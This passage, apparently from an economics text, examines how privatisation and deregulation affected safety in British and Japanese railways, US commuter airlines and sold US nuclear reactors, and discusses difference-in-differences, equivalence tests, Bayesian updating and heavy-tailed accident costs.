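| Actual after privatisation | 209 | 9 | 28 | 915 |
| Difference (standard error) | −110 (26) | −1.8 (5.0) | −15.5 (11.4) | −231 (55) |

All four types of accident were less common than expected from the trend, and for accidents to individuals and serious train accidents the difference is too large to be chance. Evans argues that the figures are strong evidence against the view that privatisation made the railways more dangerous, but he does not claim that it caused the improvement.

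That is convincing for accidents to individuals. The trend would have predicted only the 209 that happened if British Rail's accident rate had been falling by nearly 6% a year rather than 3.6%, and the standard error of the trend is just 0.3 points. The case is much weaker for fatal train collisions and derailments, which include the disasters, because their trend has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the true fall was one standard error faster, at 6.6% a year, the expected number drops to roughly eight, slightly fewer than the nine that happened. Taking the standard error of the difference at face value, the record is also consistent with about eight more accidents than expected, a rise of around 75%.

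Train accidents killed 59 people, more than the expected 39.6, because a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London in October 1999 killed 31. Evans expected 3.7 deaths per accident, the average under British Rail. But only three accidents in the whole period killed more than 30 people, so a ten-year average depends heavily on whether it includes one of them. The standard error on the difference is 28.9 deaths, larger than the difference.

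The journalist Christian Wolmar reached the opposite conclusion from detailed accounts of Ladbroke Grove and of a derailment at Hatfield in 2000, arguing that neither would have happened under British Rail. Evans accepts that this is plausible, though nobody can prove it. He replies that we know about the accidents that happened after privatisation but not those it prevented, so histories of individual disasters tend to make any change look harmful. He is right about the bias, but unlike a trend model fitted to nine events, case histories can show how a reform might cause an accident.

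Some of Britain's improvement on the trend in 1999–2003 may also come from new technology. Up to the end of the 1990s, Britain had about four fatal accidents a decade in which a train passed a red signal. After Ladbroke Grove the railways installed a system that brakes such trains automatically, and by the time of the OECD report there had been no more of these accidents. Four a decade is two every five years, which is about the size of the whole shortfall of 1.8 accidents.

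Evans found a similar pattern in Japan, where the government privatised the national railway in 1987. The earlier trend predicted 452 train accidents from 1987 to 2006, and 331 happened, but with a standard error of 70 the difference is not quite significant. The high-speed Shinkansen lines, which have very few accidents, also grew from 5% of train-kilometres in 1971 to 18% in 2006, so he repeated the analysis without them and reached the same conclusion.

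### When market structure changes the technology

All these methods treat technology as external to the industry. But firms decide when to buy new equipment, and competition can affect that decision.

US commuter airlines are the clearest example. In 1978, about three-quarters of their aircraft had piston engines, and 80% of their passenger-miles were in aircraft with fewer than 20 seats. By 1994, 72% of the fleet were turboprops and 79% of passenger-miles were in larger aircraft. Savage attributes the commuters' falling accident rate mainly to growing traffic, which required these bigger, safer aircraft, although the government also tightened commuter safety rules in 1978. Much of that traffic came from deregulation, as airlines withdrew jets from small towns. Passenger deaths per million boardings on the smaller commuter aircraft fell from 1.15 in 1980–84 to 0.62 in 1990–96.

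Evans sees something similar in American rail freight. Deregulation improved the railroads' finances, and they used the money to renew track and rolling stock. He cites a study of 1976–92 by Clarke and Loeb, who found fewer deaths than expected after deregulation and suspected that higher profits were the reason.

The effect could also run the other way. Suppose technology would have cut an industry's accident rate by 5% a year under regulation, but competition slows investment, so the rate falls by only 4% a year. After 18 years the rate is 48% of its starting level instead of 40%, so competition has made it about 21% higher than it would have been.

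Whether a study finds those accidents depends on how it removes the effect of technology. Adjusting for the type and age of each airline's aircraft will make competition appear to have no effect, because competition did harm only through the aircraft that airlines flew. Including a separate term for each year, as Rose's 1990 study does, has the same result if competition slowed every airline's progress equally. Extending the old trend will give the full 21%, but it would give the same figure if progress had slowed for an unrelated reason, such as cheap fuel.

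A researcher should adjust for equipment when studying whether competition makes firms careless with the equipment they have, but not when helping to decide whether to open a market, because opening it can change how quickly firms invest. Running the analysis with and without the adjustment shows how much the estimate depends on equipment. The researcher then needs separate evidence on why firms bought the equipment they did, such as whether similar firms in countries that kept regulation replaced theirs any sooner.

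## Removing the effect of safety regulation

US commuter airlines became much safer after 1978 as they moved to larger turboprop aircraft, but the government also rewrote the safety rules for small airlines that year. A researcher estimating the effect of competition on safety has to remove the effects of both technology and regulation. The effect of regulation can be harder to remove, because regulators decide when to change the rules and which firms to watch.

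Safety regulation can bias a study of market structure in three ways. It can change in the same years as the market. It can hold every firm to a minimum standard, which hides differences the market would otherwise have produced. Regulators can also respond to the market or to accidents, which can cancel part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

### New rules in the year of deregulation

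Savage estimated that commuter airlines in the late 1970s were at least six times as risky as large jet airlines on any measure. The 1978 rules set new requirements for pilot qualifications, pilot training and maintenance, and upgraded the list of required safety equipment. By the mid-1990s the commuters' risk was approaching that of the large airlines.

The rules, the new aircraft and competition could all have contributed, and the total doesn't show how much each did. If the rules cut accidents by 40%, larger aircraft cut them by 50%, and competition raised them by 30%, the rate would fall to 0.6 × 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.39 of its old level. A researcher who observed that fall, but knew only that the rules cut accidents by 30% to 50% and the aircraft by 40% to 60%, would estimate that competition multiplied the rate by anything from 0.39 / (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.93 to 0.39 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 1.95. Competition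 could have cut accidents by 7% or nearly doubled them.

Timing helps a little in separating the effect of the rules from that of the changing fleet. The rules took effect around 1978, while the fleet changed over fifteen years. Passenger deaths per boarding on the smaller commuter aircraft nearly halved between the early 1980s and the 1990s, which fits the change in aircraft better than the rules. But better-trained pilots stay in the workforce for years, so the rules could also have produced a slow decline.

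Changes in the market also changed which safety rules applied. From 1978, aircraft with more than 30 seats came under the stricter regulations for large airlines. The share of commuter passenger-miles flown on these aircraft rose from just over 10% in 1978 to about 60% in 1994. Some commuter airlines also chose to follow the stricter rules before they had to. Deregulation therefore brought stricter standards along with larger aircraft, so adjusting for the rules, like adjusting for equipment, removes part of deregulation's effect on safety.

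Official figures sort airlines by the rules they follow, so changes in the rules also changed the groups in the statistics. After 1990, most of the larger commuter airlines moved into the large-airline category. Savage finds the improvement among the remaining commuters more remarkable because the airlines that left had bigger aircraft. In 1997 the government lowered the threshold for the large-airline rules to 10 seats, which put more than 98% of commuter flying under them. The two categories therefore contain different sets of airlines before and after that year.

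### Minimum standards that hide the market's effect

Suppose an airline with controlled fares would choose to spend $1 million a year on maintaining each aircraft, and an airline in a price war would choose to spend $600,000. Their actual spending also depends on the legal minimum.

| Legal minimum | Airline with controlled fares | Airline in a price war | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 |
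| $800,000 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| $1,100,000 | $1,100,000 | $1,100,000 | $0 |

With the highest minimum maintenance requirement, a researcher would correctly find that competition has no effect on maintenance in that industry. This finding would not justify expecting the same in an industry without inspectors. US airline deregulation left the FAA's safety powers in place, so studies of its effect cover price competition between inspected airlines.

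No statistical adjustment can recover the hidden difference if every firm faces the same minimum. The researcher can still check whether the minimum matters by looking at how far firms exceed it. The rules probably determine firms' choices if most firms cluster just above the minimum, but probably don't if most spend well above it. Inspectors also can't set a minimum for everything. They can count a pilot's training hours more easily than they can judge whether a manager will delay a flight over a doubtful instrument, and competition may still affect that decision.

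### Regulators who respond

Inspectors may watch firms more closely when they expect trouble, as some probably did with new airlines after 1978. Suppose competition makes accidents 20% more likely, and the regulator responds with extra inspections that cut them by 15%. The accident rate then rises by only 2%, since 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02. The 2% figure is the right one for a legislator who will keep the same regulator, but 20% is closer for one who plans to cut its budget. The extra inspections would also find more violations, so a researcher who counted violations might conclude that competition had done far more harm than it had.

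Regulators also respond to accidents and public alarm. Davis and Wolfram cite earlier research showing that automatic reactor shutdowns became less common after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when the NRC increased its safety efforts. They also describe a second episode, shortly before the reactor sales. President Clinton appointed Shirley Jackson to chair the NRC in 1995. In March 1996 *Time* ran a cover story on nuclear safety, and a Senate investigation followed. Under a new programme, NRC inspectors found dozens of problems at several reactors. Between 1996 and 1998 ten reactors had outages of a year or more, and utilities later sold seven of them.

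This complicates comparisons of reactors before and after sale. A reactor that has just been through its worst years is likely to improve regardless of who owns it. If the owner repaired it thoroughly during a long outage, the improvement might even last.

Regulators may have treated reactors differently from the start. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors that went through longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events. Reviews also took about 9% longer for each standard-deviation rise in a state government's participation, and from the 1970s more liberal states tended to intervene more. Liberal politics and high electricity prices were also among the best predictors of which states opened their electricity markets. The reactors that utilities later sold may therefore have faced stricter early scrutiny, and in a simple comparison the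 effect of that scrutiny could look like an effect of the market.

### Comparing sold reactors with the ones utilities kept

Unlike airline deregulation and British privatisation, the reactor sales left a large comparison group. The reactors that utilities kept stayed under the same safety regulator and much the same economic rules. Economists use such a group in a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in affected firms with the change in unaffected firms over the same period.

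A made-up example uses unplanned shutdowns per reactor per year:

| | Before the sales | After the sales | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold reactors | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Reactors that utilities kept | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.3 |

Shutdowns fell by 0.6 a year at the sold reactors, but they also fell by 0.3 at the kept reactors, presumably because of better equipment, new rules and experience. If the sold reactors would have improved by the same 0.3 without being sold, they would have reached 0.9 shutdowns a year, so the sales prevented the other 0.3, or a third of that 0.9.

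The important assumption is that, without the sales, the two groups would have changed in parallel. The kept reactors provide the counterfactual trend that Rose and Savage had to extrapolate from earlier years. "Parallel" can mean changing by the same amount or by the same percentage. The estimated effect of 33% assumes the same amount, which would have brought the sold reactors to 0.9. If they had instead improved by 30%, as the kept ones did, they would have reached 0.84, and the estimated effect would be 29%. The choice makes little difference here, but it can make a large one when the two groups start far apart.

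### What the sales did to output

Davis and Wolfram used this method to study how much electricity the reactors produced. Their equation is, in slightly simplified form:

Y = β₁ × Sold + β₂ × Age + δ + ω + ε

Y is one reactor's output in one month, as a percentage of the capacity its designers intended. Sold is 0 until the utility sells the reactor and 1 afterwards, so β₁ measures the effect of the sale in percentage points. δ is a constant for each reactor that accounts for its permanent features, such as its design or location. ω is a constant for each month that accounts for anything that affected all reactors equally, such as a nationwide safety rule. ε is whatever remains. The estimate uses more than 36,000 monthly observations of 103 reactors from 1970 to 2009.

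With only the monthly constants, the estimated effect of the sales on output is 6.5 points. Adding the reactor constants raises the estimate to 10.4, because the sold reactors had performed worse than the others before the sales. In the published version, Davis and Wolfram attribute the gain mainly to shorter outages. Their daily data suggest that a sold reactor ran about 13 or 14 more days a year. Reactors in both groups averaged 98% of full power when they were on, so the sold reactors did not run at higher power.

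Average employment fell by 18% at the six sold plants that Davis and Wolfram could follow from the late 1990s to 2002, compared with about 6.5% at 24 utility plants. The larger drop could reflect corner-cutting or the end of overstaffing, and six plants are too few to settle which.

They also tried to separate the effect of concentration from the effect of selling reactors. Each additional reactor run by the same company was associated with 0.48 points more output, so moving from a company with one reactor to one with seventeen would add 7.7 points. The estimate is not statistically significant for all reactors together, but it is larger and significant among those that utilities never sold. They attribute most of the improvement to the sales rather than to consolidation. This is some of the most direct evidence on concentration in the nuclear industry, although it concerns output rather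 than safety.

### Hausman's four measures of safety

Running for more days could make a reactor more dangerous, since most unplanned shutdowns can only happen while it is running. Thirteen extra days on top of about 330 is a 4% increase, so if the risk per day stayed the same, we would expect about 4% more events a year. Hausman applied difference-in-differences to several measures of safety. She compared the reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, quarter by quarter, allowing for nationwide trends and differences between plants, such as size and technology.

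Hausman found reductions at the sold plants in four outcomes. Each has at least one possible explanation other than safer operation:

| Outcome | Change at sold plants, relative to kept plants | Another possible reason for a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events, which are unplanned shutdowns or power changes that indicate a malfunction | Fewer | Owners work to avoid the particular events that the regulator counts |
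| Fires | Fewer | Plants report fewer of the minor ones |
| Escalated enforcement actions, the NRC's response to more serious violations | Fewer | Inspectors look less closely or become more lenient |
| Workers' exposure to radiation | Lower | Outages are shorter, and workers receive most of their dose during outages |

All four estimates are in the favourable direction. If the sales had no effect and the outcomes were independent, this would happen by chance one time in 16. But a badly run plant tends to do badly on several outcomes at once, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate studies would be.

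Hausman calls the individual estimates noisy because unsafe events are infrequent, but she reports that they hold up under a number of specifications. In her 2011 working paper, she wrote that safety did not deteriorate after the sales and in some cases improved. In the abstract of the published version, she made the firmer claim that safety improved.

Davis and Wolfram's figures on automatic shutdowns, or scrams, show how much noise to expect. In a scram, a safety system rapidly inserts the control rods. Scrams make up much of what analysts count as initiating events. US reactors had 831 scrams between 1999 and 2009, or 0.73 per reactor-year. Davis and Wolfram estimated that the sales reduced scrams by 30% (p = 0.09), which implies a standard error of about 18 percentage points and a 95% range from about 65% fewer to 5% more. In their simple plot of the two groups' scram rates over time,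 both fell steadily and showed little sign of diverging.

The uncertainty is close to what chance alone would produce. Suppose all 48 sales had happened at the start of 2001, the middle of the period when most of them took place, and that the scram rate was constant. The sold reactors would then have had about 70 scrams in the two years before the sales and 315 in the nine years after. The 55 kept reactors would have had about 80 and 361. For a ratio built from four Poisson counts, the standard error of its logarithm is approximately the square root of the sum of their inverses:

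√(1/70 + 1/315 + 1/80 + 1/361) = 0.18

For 80% power, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, or 0.51 on this scale, which corresponds to a fall of 40% or a rise of two-thirds. Comparisons of this kind could therefore easily miss a 25% change in either direction, even though scrams are thousands of times more common than core-damage accidents. Most of the uncertainty comes from the two counts for the short periods before the sales, so extending the record further back would help more than adding another decade after the sales.

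### Why sold plants might be safer

Hausman's explanation is the lost-output argument that unsafe events cause outages, which cost an owner more at market prices. At Davis and Wolfram's prices, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $53,000 an hour after fuel, so a 30-day forced shutdown costs its owner about $38 million. If a $1 million repair reduced the chance of such a shutdown by five percentage points, it would save the owner an expected $1.9 million, and the owner would make the repair. A utility that could recover 90% of the loss from its customers would save only $190,000 and might put the repair off.

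The incentive can also work in the opposite direction. Suppose engineers want to stop the reactor for five days to inspect a part whose failure could cause a meltdown. The inspection would lower the chance of a meltdown by 1 in 10,000 and lose $6.4 million in sales. If a meltdown would cost the owner $8 billion, the inspection is worth $800,000 to the owner, who will skip it unless the regulator requires it. The utility might go ahead because it bears only $640,000 of the lost sales. If a meltdown would cost society $200 billion, the inspection is worth $20 million to society, so skipping it leaves society worse off.

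In this example, the sale leads to better maintenance against common faults and less caution about a rare disaster. A count of initiating events would reflect only the better maintenance. The numbers are invented, and real owners have other reasons to fear a meltdown, but the example shows how Hausman's mechanism could be right about every outcome she measured and still reveal little about the risk of a rare disaster.

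### What the comparison doesn't remove

**Which reactors utilities sold.** Davis and Wolfram argue that owners did not pick out reactors with good prospects, because states usually made the decision. In every state except Michigan, either all of the reactors were sold or none were. But the sold reactors were mostly in the Northeast and Midwest, while two-thirds of the kept ones were in the South. Excluding the Northeast, which had more than half of the sold reactors, barely changes the estimated effect on output. Excluding the long outages of 1996–98 lowers the estimate somewhat, but it remains large.

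Those checks concern output, and measures of safety could be more sensitive. Suppose each of the ten reactors with long outages had three extra enforcement actions a year while the NRC was pursuing its problems. That would add 0.44 actions a year to the average for sold reactors and 0.16 to the average for kept ones. When the trouble ended, enforcement actions would fall by 0.27 a year more in the sold group than in the kept group, and a researcher using this method would attribute the difference to the sales. A researcher can test for this by leaving out the troubled reactors or starting the comparison before the trouble began.

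In April 2000, in the middle of the sales, the NRC replaced its system for judging reactors with the Reactor Oversight Process. The new process uses colours from green to red to rate each plant on inspectors' findings and a set of indicators, including unplanned scrams. Plants with worse ratings get more inspections. The process applied to all reactors, so the monthly or quarterly constants remove any effect that was the same for both groups.

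Comparing sold reactors with kept ones may not remove all of the effect of regulation. Suppose sold reactors had one enforcement action a year before 2000, kept reactors had half of one, and the regulator's new process halved enforcement everywhere. Actions would then fall by 0.5 a year at sold reactors and by 0.25 at kept ones. A model that assumes the process reduced actions by the same number at every reactor would wrongly attribute a reduction of 0.25 actions per reactor per year to the sales, while one that assumes the same percentage reduction would correctly find no effect. The new process also gave owners a reason to avoid scrams, and an owner who loses more from a shutdown might respond more strongly. In that case the improvement at sold plants would be real but would depend on the regulator's scheme.

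After the Three Mile Island accident, the companies that ran US reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects plants, rates them and shares lessons between them. Other operators learn how each company did, and insurers take the ratings into account. INPO covers both groups of reactors, so comparing them removes the effect of any general improvement it brought. The comparison would not remove the effect of any extra attention INPO gave to the worst plants, which in the late 1990s were mostly plants that utilities were about to sell.

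Competition might also weaken INPO if companies that had become rivals were less willing to tell each other about their mistakes. This would make every reactor more dangerous, including the ones that utilities kept. Difference-in-differences would miss any harm that affected both groups equally.

When a reactor was sold, it usually moved to market prices and also got a new company with its own managers and procedures. The new managers might have improved safety even if rates had stayed regulated. One way to separate the two effects is to look at reactors that changed hands but kept the same pricing. For example, FirstEnergy, formed by a merger of utilities in 1997, took over four reactors from the merged companies. There are few such cases, and mergers can themselves affect safety.

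Some companies ran both sold and kept reactors. Entergy, originally a Southern utility, bought reactors in the Northeast and still had five under regulated rates in the South in 2009. If lessons from the bought reactors improved the Southern ones, the comparison would understate the benefit of the sales. Davis and Wolfram see little sign of this in output, which was essentially flat at the kept reactors during the 2000s.

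**The electricity grid.** A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs power, normally from the grid, to run its cooling pumps. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection, a tsunami destroyed the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Chen-Hao Tsai's *Electricity Market Restructuring, Grid Reliability, and Nuclear Power Plant Safety* examines whether opening electricity markets made US reactors more likely to suffer problems that began on the grid.

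He collected the grid problems that 104 reactors reported to the NRC between 1990 and 2011 and that led to a shutdown or a loss of outside power. Because most reactors had only a few, he modelled the time until each one with a Cox regression, which estimates how much a condition multiplies the chance of an event at any moment. The condition was whether an independent organisation had taken over the local grid and was running a wholesale market. Grid problems became significantly more likely after that change, especially in summer, when the lines are most crowded.

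Tsai traces the increase to unexpected disturbances from new ways of operating the grid, in which power travelled much further than designers in the 1970s had assumed. He found no sign that equipment failures or human errors on the grid were responsible, which counts against the idea that companies had cut back on maintenance.

His treatment is the market around a reactor, not the reactor's owner. A utility that kept its reactor in such a market faced the same grid as a company that bought one there. Most of the sold reactors were in these markets, so in Hausman's comparison grid problems would make the new owners look worse than they were. But grid problems should be counted when asking whether opening the market made reactors safer. Losses of grid power dominated the risk in the NRC's recent precursor analyses, so a market could have fewer initiating events overall and still have more of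 the kind that can lead to core damage.

### The replication

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Tsai and Zhen Lei directly check Hausman's result for initiating events. After correcting several problems with the data and methods in this line of research, they find that the effect of the sales is much smaller and less significant. It becomes consistently insignificant when they use only the years before 2008, or leave out 2008 and 2009.

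Leaving out 2008 and 2009 shrinks the sample, but in the rough calculation for scrams this makes the estimate only slightly less precise. The two "after" counts fall from 315 and 361 to 245 and 281, and the standard error rises from 0.181 to 0.186. The estimate must therefore have become insignificant mainly because it was closer to zero in the other years.

A real effect might appear late. Utilities sold a quarter of the 48 reactors between 2004 and 2007, so those reactors had few years under their new owners before 2008. New managers may also take time to improve a plant, and in Davis and Wolfram's data the sold reactors had fewer outage days than the others only from 2004 onwards. But the data are so noisy that two good years for one group could equally be luck.

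Changes in electricity prices offer a further test of Hausman's mechanism. Wholesale prices were high in 2008 and fell sharply in 2009, so a shutdown then cost an owner much less. If owners are careful because a shutdown would lose them sales, the effect should be weaker in 2009, unless it works through habits and equipment that outlast a change in price. Two years of data could not settle this, but a longer record that includes the low prices of the following decade might.

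Hausman's *Comment* (2019), a two-page reply in the same volume of *Energy Economics*, addresses the issues that Lei and Tsai raise. The exchange concerns initiating events and does not change the results for fires, enforcement and radiation exposure. Those three outcomes are less closely connected to a meltdown or depend more on how inspectors and plants behave. The journal that published Hausman's original study also posts its data, so readers can rerun the analysis with and without the disputed choices.

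The more cautious wording of her working paper holds up better than the published claim. The evidence gives little reason to think the sales made ordinary safety much worse, since even the corrected estimates show no sign of a large increase in initiating events. Whether the sales made reactors safer is much less certain.

### Other countries

Hausman's mechanism requires owners to respond to market prices by avoiding outages. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) checked whether they did so elsewhere by extending Davis and Wolfram's analysis to nearly all the world's reactors. For each reactor, he recorded whether its owner also ran the power lines or sold power at regulated rates, whether the owner was mostly public or private, and whether a competitive wholesale market set its output. He found large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada, and modest gains or none in other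 countries.

French and American reactors illustrate how hard it is to link reliability to market structure. Researchers writing in 1993 found French reactors more reliable, and credited standard designs and a single national monopoly that could pass lessons from plant to plant. From 2009 to 2018, US reactors were available 92% of the time and French ones 73%, though a single company still ran the French fleet. An economist who studied only one of these periods could have confidently concluded that monopoly helps reliability or that it hurts it, depending on the period.

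If market prices did not reduce outages in most countries, we have less reason to expect that they improved safety there. Countries also have different safety regulators, and Benson's comparison of reliability doesn't show how much that matters.

### Hausman's own limits on the result

The most important risk at a nuclear plant is a catastrophe, which Hausman says she could not measure. She used the best public data on safety and assumed that fewer unsafe events indicate a lower risk of disaster. The accident record is too short to confirm this assumption.

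She also warns that the result depends on a strict safety regulator. An owner avoids safety problems partly because the NRC can close a plant it considers unsafe, which costs the owner a lot of money. With a weaker regulator, a fault might cause no outage, and an owner selling at market prices would have a strong incentive to keep the plant running. In Moses and Savage's formula, the effect of E (economic incentives) depends on B (safety regulation). Comparing sold and kept reactors under one regulator can't show how the sales would have affected safety under another.

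The incentive also weakens when an owner expects to close a reactor soon. The owner then has few years of profit left to protect, and might skip a repair that would have paid for itself over twenty years. Hausman thinks the regulator would matter most in such a case.

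## Reading a null result

Lei and Tsai found no statistically significant effect of the reactor sales on initiating events once they left out 2008 and 2009. Several studies of airline deregulation also found no significant effect. These null results mean only that the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. To support the stronger claim that competition doesn't affect safety, a researcher has to show that any effect large enough to matter would probably have shown up.

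### The interval and the smallest effect that matters

Oster and Zorn's "other jet carriers" had 11 accidents in 1979–85. They would have had about eight at the trunk airlines' accident rate. The difference is not significant, but the exact 95% interval for a count of 11 runs from 5.5 to 19.7, so these carriers' accident rate could have been anywhere from 30% below the trunk airlines' rate to two and a half times as high. A reader who saw only "no significant difference" would not know that the data allow for so much extra risk.

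A reader can therefore learn more from the interval than from the significance test. The reader should compare the interval with the smallest effect that would change a decision, ideally one the researcher chose before seeing the data. The table makes this comparison for four invented studies, assuming that a rise in accidents of less than 20% wouldn't change a decision.

| 95% interval for the change in accidents | Significant? | Conclusion |
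|---|---|---|
| −6% to +9% | No | Competition does no important harm |
| −40% to +70% | No | The study can't tell |
| +3% to +12% | Yes | Competition does harm, but too little to matter |
| +5% to +90% | Yes | Competition does harm, perhaps a lot |

The first two studies both have null results, but only the first is reassuring.

The smallest increase in accident risk that matters depends on the benefits of the market change. Hausman estimates that the sold reactors generate more than 40 billion extra kilowatt-hours a year. At $60 per megawatt-hour, less $7 for fuel, that is worth about $2.1 billion. If each of the 48 sold reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a core-damage accident each year, and an accident costs society $200 billion, the expected damage is about $1 billion a year. The risk would then have to more than triple before the added damage exceeded the value of the added electricity.

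A legislator might accept that threshold, but people who live near a reactor would probably choose a far lower one, because they would suffer much of the damage and get little of the benefit. The threshold also falls if an accident could cost much more than $200 billion.

### Equivalence tests

The null hypothesis in an ordinary significance test is that there is no effect. In an equivalence test, it is that the effect is at least as large as the smallest one that matters. Researchers usually run an equivalence test as two one-sided tests, one against a large rise and one against a large fall. If both reject their null hypotheses at the 5% level, the effect is probably too small to matter in either direction.

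Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the chosen limits, so checking the interval is enough. The interval is 90% because each test uses only one end of it and allows a 5% chance of error there. The US Food and Drug Administration generally applies this rule to generic drugs, requiring the 90% interval for a drug's absorption to lie between 80% and 125% of the original's.

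For Oster and Zorn's other jet carriers, the 90% interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.78 to 2.3. The lower end is within the limits of 0.67 and 1.5, but the upper end is not. The data rule out that these airlines were a third safer than the trunk airlines, but not that they were 50% more dangerous.

A researcher who cares only about harm needs only the test against a large rise. Davis and Wolfram's estimate for scrams, a 30% fall with a standard error of about 18 points, is also a null result by the usual two-sided test. But the upper end of its 90% interval is almost zero, so it is fairly strong evidence that the sales did not make scrams more common.

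If better data moved that estimate to zero and left the standard error unchanged, the 90% interval would run from a 30% fall to a 30% rise, which would no longer rule out a 25% rise. Corrections like Lei and Tsai's, which shrink an apparent benefit, can therefore also weaken the evidence against harm.

Showing that an effect is small takes about as much data as detecting one. If competition has no effect, a researcher needs about 340 accidents in each of two equal groups for an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% rise, compared with the 430 needed to detect such a rise. Core damage accidents are too rare for a researcher to do either.

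### What ten years without a meltdown can tell us

Bayes' rule determines how much a null result should change someone's mind. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a market change doubled the risk of core damage at 50 reactors, and a 50% chance that it had no effect. Then ten years pass without an accident.

1. Fifty reactors running for ten years give 500 reactor-years. At 1 in 10,000, the expected number of accidents is 0.05, or 0.1 if the risk has doubled.
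2. The chance of seeing no accident is e^(−0.05), or 95.1%, if the risk is unchanged, and e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, if it has doubled.
3. The observer's new belief that the risk has doubled is 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.951), or 48.8%.

Ten years of safe operation have changed the observer's estimate by about one percentage point. Someone who started at 10% would end at 9.6%. People who disagreed before the decade would disagree almost as much after it, and neither side would be unreasonable.

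To lower the probability of a doubled risk from 50% to 5%, the accident-free record has to be 19 times as likely under the old risk as under the doubled one. That requires 10,000 × ln 19, or about 29,000 reactor-years. Fifty reactors would take almost 600 years to accumulate that many.

The same ten years are much stronger evidence against very large effects.

| Possible effect on the risk | Chance of no accident in ten years | Belief in that effect afterwards, starting from 50% |
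|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 90.5% | 48.8% |
| Tenfold rise | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Hundredfold rise | 0.7% | 0.7% |

A single accident would be more informative than the quiet decade, but it would not settle the matter either, since it would raise the belief in a doubling only from 50% to 66%.

### Why the worst accidents may behave differently

Because catastrophes are so rare, researchers rely on results for ordinary accidents. One reason these results may not apply to catastrophes is that the causes can differ, as critics of Heinrich's ratio point out. For example, a plant's record of routine shutdowns doesn't show whether its sea wall could stop a tsunami like the one at Fukushima.

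*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) collects 174 accidents at nuclear facilities worldwide and estimates the cost of each in 2013 dollars. Among accidents that cost more than $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million for the 44 before 1980 to $77 million for the 59 later ones, but the most expensive accidents became much worse relative to the typical one. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174.

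The later costs fit a Pareto distribution, a standard model for quantities with a few enormous values. If *u* is the threshold for inclusion, here $20 million, the probability that an accident costs more than *x* is

P(cost > x) = (u / x)^α

A smaller α means a heavier tail. Wheatley and colleagues estimate α at about 0.55, so accidents that cost ten times as much are only about 3.5 times as rare. When α is 1 or less, the average cost is mathematically infinite. In practice losses have some maximum, and the average depends heavily on it. They calculate that the world should expect about $1.5 billion of damage a year if Fukushima is about as bad as an accident can get, and $5.5 billion if accidents ten times worse are possible.

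With costs like these, disasters can become more common even as the total number of accidents falls. Suppose competition halves the number of accidents above $20 million but lowers α from 0.7 to 0.55. Accidents above $20 billion, 1,000 times the threshold, then become about 40% more common, but a researcher who counted accidents would report a large improvement. Detecting that change in α would take about 280 accidents in each group, but only 59 occurred worldwide in 35 years.

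The worst accidents may follow a pattern of their own. Four accidents, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, score between 7 and 8 on a logarithmic scale of radiation released, and none of the others scores above 5. Each point means ten times as much radiation, so the gap between the two groups is at least a hundredfold. Wheatley and colleagues call such outliers "dragon-kings" and suggest that beyond some point an accident becomes uncontrollable. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) reaches the same conclusion with further tests, although it notes that the shape of the data weakens those tests.

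This evidence is limited because the radiation analysis uses only 15 accidents, and the equivalent test on damage falls just short of significance. Wheatley and colleagues also suspect that part of the fall in the median came from companies reporting more small events after Three Mile Island, although the $20 million threshold should remove much of that effect. The change around 1980 had no clear link to competition, and Wheatley and colleagues leave the comparison of accidents in restructured and monopoly electricity industries to future research. The data therefore show that ordinary and extreme accidents can move in opposite directions, but they don't show that competition causes this.

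### Losses larger than the firm can pay

A firm's incentive to prevent an accident also weakens once the damage exceeds what the firm could pay, as in the earlier example of the skipped reactor inspection. Firms bear a larger share of the cost of a small accident than of a catastrophic one, so studies of ordinary accidents show how competition affects safety where firms have the most reason to be careful.

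The Price-Anderson Act limits the liability of US reactor owners. When Dubin and Rothwell (1987) described it in *Preparing for the Improbable*, private insurance covered the first $160 million of damage outside the plant. Every reactor owner in the country would then pay up to $5 million per reactor, about $500 million in total. The plant's owner, builders and suppliers owed the public nothing beyond that. Congress has since raised these limits considerably, but they remain far below the cost of an accident like Fukushima.

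Dubin and Rothwell modelled how the payments would affect when a utility installed safety equipment that the NRC had required after Three Mile Island. With a payment of $5 million per reactor, a utility would wait 3.8 years to install it at an average plant. Raising the payment to $65 million would shorten the wait only to 3.6 years, presumably because owners owe the same amount whichever reactor has the accident. If the payment were 30% lower for plants with the equipment, the wait would fall to less than 1.7 years. This suggests that how closely a payment follows a firm's own risk can matter more than its size.

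These payments also give concentration a small advantage. Under the 1987 rules, a company with one reactor would owe up to $5 million after an accident anywhere in the industry, and a company with 17 would owe up to $85 million. The larger company would therefore have more reason to care about safety at other companies' plants.

Dubin and Rothwell point out that Three Mile Island cost its owner more than it cost the public. The cleanup alone was expected to cost $1 billion, and regulators did not make customers contribute until after the plant's undamaged reactor had restarted in 1985. An owner therefore has strong reasons to avoid melting a core. It has the least incentive to prevent a large release of radiation after a core melts, which does most of the damage to everyone else.

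### How long a quiet period has to last

People who study war have a similar problem. The major powers have not fought a war on the scale of the world wars since 1945, and many scholars think that alliances, trade and democracy have made large wars less likely. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, asks whether the record is long enough to show that they have.

He used data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and called the deadliest quarter "large", meaning at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. The rate halved, which looks like a real change.

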